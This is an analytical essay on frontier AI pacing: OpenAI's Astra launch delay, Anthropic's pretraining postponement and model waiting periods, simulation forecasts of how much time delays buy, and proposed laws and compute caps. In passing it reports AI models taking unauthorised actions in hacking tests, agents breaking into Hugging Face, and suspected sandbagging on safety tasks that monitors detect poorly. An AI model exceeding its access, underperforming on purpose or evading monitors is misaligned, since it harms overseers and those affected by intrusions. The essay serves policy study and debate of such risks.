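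Anthropic's own record gave reasons for doubt. Its models had gained unauthorised access during tests after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic did later pause some training after Claude took unauthorised actions.

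Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out around 1 September. Google and Meta also announced updates to their leading models that week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. There is no evidence that any of them sped up because of OpenAI's pause, and they had probably been preparing these releases for some time.

None of these releases seems to have matched Astra before it went on sale. OpenAI reported that Astra beat Fable 5.1 on a wide range of tests, and Fable 5.1 scored three points lower on Epoch AI's index. The delay therefore probably postponed public access to that level of ability by its full length, a few weeks. A much longer delay might not have postponed access by its full length, because Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Astra in November.

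### What the delay cost OpenAI

During the delay, OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.6 Sol while Anthropic was selling Fable 5, which several people who had tried both considered more capable. Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen behind the release pace of its rivals and open-weight developers. Both companies were preparing to go public, so a slower launch could also affect investors' views of them. The lost sales are hard to estimate because a shortage of computing capacity would have limited early sales of Astra anyway.

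The staged launch drew complaints from subscribers who could not use the model OpenAI had just announced, and Sam Altman apologised for a "messy" rollout. OpenAI compensated paid users with one extra reset of their usage limits for each day they waited.

The pause may have helped OpenAI keep staff. Its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and other senior people had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, continuing would have done OpenAI more harm than is assumed in the racing models, because a company that ignored its researchers' worries could lose the people who build its AI models.

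### Deciding when enough time has passed

Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign. She wants companies to take "enough time" to meet a safety standard instead of observing a fixed delay. OpenAI's handling of its largest training run broadly fits that approach, because the company delayed the run pending new security requirements rather than until a set date.

However, OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the run restarted on 28 August because it was safe enough or because OpenAI had too much to lose by waiting longer. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally".

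Outside checks were limited too. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government's voluntary review, but its president, Greg Brockman, declined to describe the process. AISI did not have time to finish testing how well monitors would work when Astra carried out long tasks. A delay of several weeks could have given outside testers more than a few days, which would have made the results easier to trust.

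After the launch, Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it did not like. AISI's tests had found no sabotage of safety research, but they covered simulated work and a narrow range of misconduct. *GPT-6 Astra*, an online review of the system card, called better behaviour combined with a greater ability to hide misconduct "exactly the scary combination".

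Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that a test with no observed failures does not establish that Astra will behave reliably elsewhere. OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use could provide better evidence, particularly if the company published how often it stopped Astra and let outsiders check a sample of cases. But those figures would still leave out the sandbagging that worries Williams, because OpenAI's monitors are poor at detecting it.

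## Forecasts of how much time a delay buys

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked forecasters how changes to the launch date, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect measurable signs of acceleration, meaning a faster race between AI developers with lower safety standards. OpenAI reported that the forecasters expected a further six-month delay to reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received.

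OpenAI published the direction of these forecasts but not their size, so nobody can check how accurate they were. It launched GPT-4 on 14 March without the six-month delay. It had learned from recent launches that avoiding publicity has limited effect when a product gives people easy access to new abilities. ChatGPT's quiet launch is the obvious example.

Delaying GPT-4 another six months would have moved its launch to September 2023. No rival matched it until about March 2024, so the public would probably have waited six months longer for a model that good. The effect on the race between AI companies is much less certain, because ChatGPT had already prompted other companies to speed up.

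### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the calls in 2023 to pause AI development made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

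Two developments had changed Amodei's mind by September 2026. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet. Researchers could now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. Amodei thought slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, and if companies spent that time on alignment.

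The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. It took further steps on 30 November.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

In the second essay, Amodei announced several delays that affect different people.

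| Measure | What has to wait | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed pretraining | The first stage of training the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Paused general release | Public access to new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve |
| Limited internal deployment | Full staff use of one frontier model | During further testing and work on controls |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days |

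According to StanislavKrym's extract from the essay, Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most came from the teams that build and run its models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that figure does not show how many were serious.

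*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that continuing smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

These measures seem inconsistent with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause when safety measures lagged behind. Nine months later, the company judged its safety measures inadequate for its next model and postponed it, much as the old commitment would have required. But Anthropic now decides case by case and can reverse a delay without breaking a promise. This makes the delay easier to adopt but gives rivals little reason to count on another.

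One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and a company that has just finished one generation of models might spend some weeks on later stages of training before starting the next anyway. Another reader replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Anthropic's outside evaluators could better settle the question. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them. If they confirmed that Anthropic had planned to start the next generation in November and had the chips to do so, most of the doubt would be gone.

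### From weeks of waiting to weeks of delay

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much later dangerous abilities would arrive under these measures. It simulates a feedback loop in which human researchers and AI models use computing power to run experiments, which yield better training methods. Better methods and more chips produce a more capable model, which does more of the next round of research. Improvements also get harder to find, which slows the loop. The forecasters compare the dates on which AI reaches certain milestones with and without a delay. Because many inputs are uncertain, they report the median of a wide range of results.

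Lifland uses two milestones. The earlier is when AI matches the best human researchers at AI research and can fully automate that work, and the later is when it can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) also estimates the delay to superintelligence, using the project's latest simulation.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
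|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

By contrast, in the simulation, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of that time. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate seems to contradict Amodei's claim that Anthropic will fall far short of making up the whole delay, but the estimate may be about AI progress in general and his claim about the next model's release date. That model could come out several weeks late and still be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November, because researchers spent those weeks improving its training methods. The delay would then set back the model's release much more than overall progress.

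A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the research itself and applies again to every new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newer AI models double the speed of research every six months. A company restricted to models that are 14 days old then works about 5% slower, and one restricted to models that are 60 days old works about 20% slower. If the speed doubled every two months, the same waits would slow research by about 15% and 50%. The wait therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, which fits Amodei's description of it as a "control rod" and explains why the estimated delay grows from one milestone to the next.

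Gould and Bostock point out, however, that researchers continue their work during a 60-day wait, using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

### How far to trust the estimates

A waiting period slows research only by withholding the help a new model would have given, so the estimates depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research. METR's November findings suggest that the speedup is already large at Anthropic, but the forecasts extend well beyond that evidence, to a period when AI does all of the research.

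These forecasts also assume more than Anthropic has promised. The figures for the 14-day wait apply if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, but it adopted the wait as an experiment. Lifland generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

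If Anthropic waits alone, the forecast delay applies at most to its own progress. A rival a few weeks behind could reach the milestone first, just as a rival's launch can end a hold on public access. The close agreement between Lifland's figures and those of Gould and Bostock is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because all the figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

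Anthropic could gain more from the pretraining delay than 2 to 3 days, even if that estimate is right. No one can steal a model's weights before training begins, and the company has at least six weeks to secure its systems before then. Having more than 100 additional people work on safety and security could also matter more than a few days, particularly if they keep doing so after January.

### Making a waiting period hard to evade

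A company can get much of the benefit of a new model before its training officially ends. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise, which covers the first 14 days "after training" each model that advances the frontier. That wording leaves open whether researchers may use an unfinished version, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview.

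annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a stricter rule. Before using any checkpoint of a new model for anything except safety testing, a developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact weights and then wait a set number of days. The law might start at 10 days and increase the wait to as many as 90. If a new model were already causing harm, the auditor could approve a repaired version early.

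Under this proposal, the developer could continue training while it waited. annawang fears that a rule against further training would encourage companies to save fewer checkpoints for testing. During such a pause, training methods would also keep improving, so ability could jump more when training resumed. Anthropic's pretraining delay carries some risk of this larger jump. Its 14-day wait does not, because it restricts only what researchers may do with a model and lets them keep training it.

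Even a well-enforced delay may be too short to find the problems that matter most. Some problems appear only when many copies of a model work together or when one copy works on a task for a long time, and annawang expects such problems to need longer tests as models improve.

### Amodei's case for a law

Amodei thinks companies cannot go much further alone. Coordination would let them slow down without giving up their commercial positions, but some forms of it are legally difficult without government support. The second essay therefore proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and limits on the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit is the 60- to 90-day waiting period, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

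Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways to control the pace more generally, which were to limit the computing power companies spend on AI research or to block new models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei is open to both but prefers blocking models, because a company could then move faster by making its technology safer. The rule he prefers is close to the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February. This is less inconsistent than it first appears, because Anthropic stopped promising to meet the condition alone and now wants its competitors to meet it too.

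Lifland doubts that officials can judge well which models are safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes. Lifland would still rather have the government make this decision than trust companies with it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on research that improves AI capabilities. Companies would log what their chips do, separate capabilities research from everything else, and let an auditor check the totals. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on customers and 4% on other research. A cap would shift most of the 64% to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year.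 They acknowledge that the boundary between capabilities research and other work is hard to define.

elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as limits on the age of models, or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately while an age limit has its main effect later. The same age limit takes away more of a company's speed as progress accelerates, as in the invented figures above.

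Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a single company could do more before any law passes by pausing its capabilities research under its own definition of a pause, moving the researchers to alignment and products, and resuming if nobody followed. Being free to resume limits how far the company could fall behind. Irving also argues that promising in advance to pause if others do is not necessarily easier than pausing, because the company would have to act on ambiguous signs of what its rivals were doing. Anthropic's delay is similar in that the company is moving staff and using its own definition of a pause, but much of its capabilities research continues, and the end of the delay depends on its safety work, not on how OpenAI or Google responds.

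### Why the forecasters want longer

By the AI Futures Project's figures, Amodei's waiting period would gain much less than the year or two he considers valuable, a criticism Gould and Bostock also make. A 15% cap might gain a year, but Larsen and Dean think even that would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the year to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, because researchers are not close to finding a method of aligning superintelligent AI that deserves high confidence. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would require China's agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research,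 but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

How much a delay helps depends mainly on how hard alignment turns out to be. If companies can fix the remaining problems with better engineering and closer monitoring, a year of concentrated work could achieve a lot. But if alignment needs a scientific advance that nobody can schedule, the year might end with the same uncertainty and much more capable models waiting to be trained. None of the simulations can resolve this question, because they estimate when AI abilities will arrive, not when alignment research will succeed.

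Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution will reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz calls this optimistic view the operational excellence theory and thinks it holds for most problems with today's models, but that Anthropic's standards are still far too low for superintelligence. Mowshowitz also argues that by racing to lead the industry so that it can set an example, Anthropic encourages others to copy the racing as well as the example. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal law should let states set stricter rules and should leave companies liable for the harm they cause.

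Häggström reacted more harshly, comparing AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 to 85 km/h is not an adequate response. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six waits would total only 84 days.

Another objection is that safety research may benefit more from extra chips than from extra time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) analyses a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from customers early on, without slowing capabilities research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research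 did at most one percentage point better. But Gan's model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it does not test a delay of many years, which Lifland wants. Its results suggest that a short delay is worth little without a large increase in safety research, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's staff transfers.

### Would a delay help China?

If Chinese developers kept their pace, a 60- to 90-day wait would use up a few months of the American lead, which is at most about 6 to 12 months. A year's delay could use up all of it. People who fear that an authoritarian government will reach advanced AI first see this as the strongest reason not to slow down, and Amodei shares that fear enough to reject a complete pause.

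In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies that the important American advantage is in chips. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China in total, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. This might let the American company do research 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. American companies could therefore use some of their lead for safety and security and still keep up afterwards. The US could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China, even if their models were equally good.

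Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If so, cutting capabilities research from 64% of a company's computing power to 15% would halve its speed, leaving the company slightly slower than a Chinese counterpart that made no cut. The calculation is crude, and American companies are also buying more chips. But it suggests that the American advantage could more easily allow moderate pacing than a 15% cap lasting several years.

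The argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips in one project or got around American export controls, both of which Parrack discusses. On the other hand, an unhurried company might avoid some time-consuming failures. By Parrack's account, OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so careful development might slow a company less than it appears to.

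*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American delay could also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced models and methods to steal. How much it would slow them depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American work, and there is too little evidence on distillation to estimate the effect. Better security is more likely to help, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the weights. The weeks Anthropic spends protecting its weights may therefore preserve more of the American lead than they use up.

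### What investors made of it

Anthropic had been a public company for less than a month when it announced the delays. Nolan reports that its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened that morning. The Straits Times reports a gain of about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading.

The 8% gain is weak evidence that delay costs a company little. It implies that the shares closed at around $91.50 before the announcement, so they had already risen by at least 10% from the previous week, when they were below $83. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The essay also called for a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors, which investors might welcome even if they disliked the delay.

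During the six-week delay, customers could still buy every model they had been using, and the postponed model was probably many months from sale. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models is more likely to reduce its revenue, but the company has not said when the pause will end.
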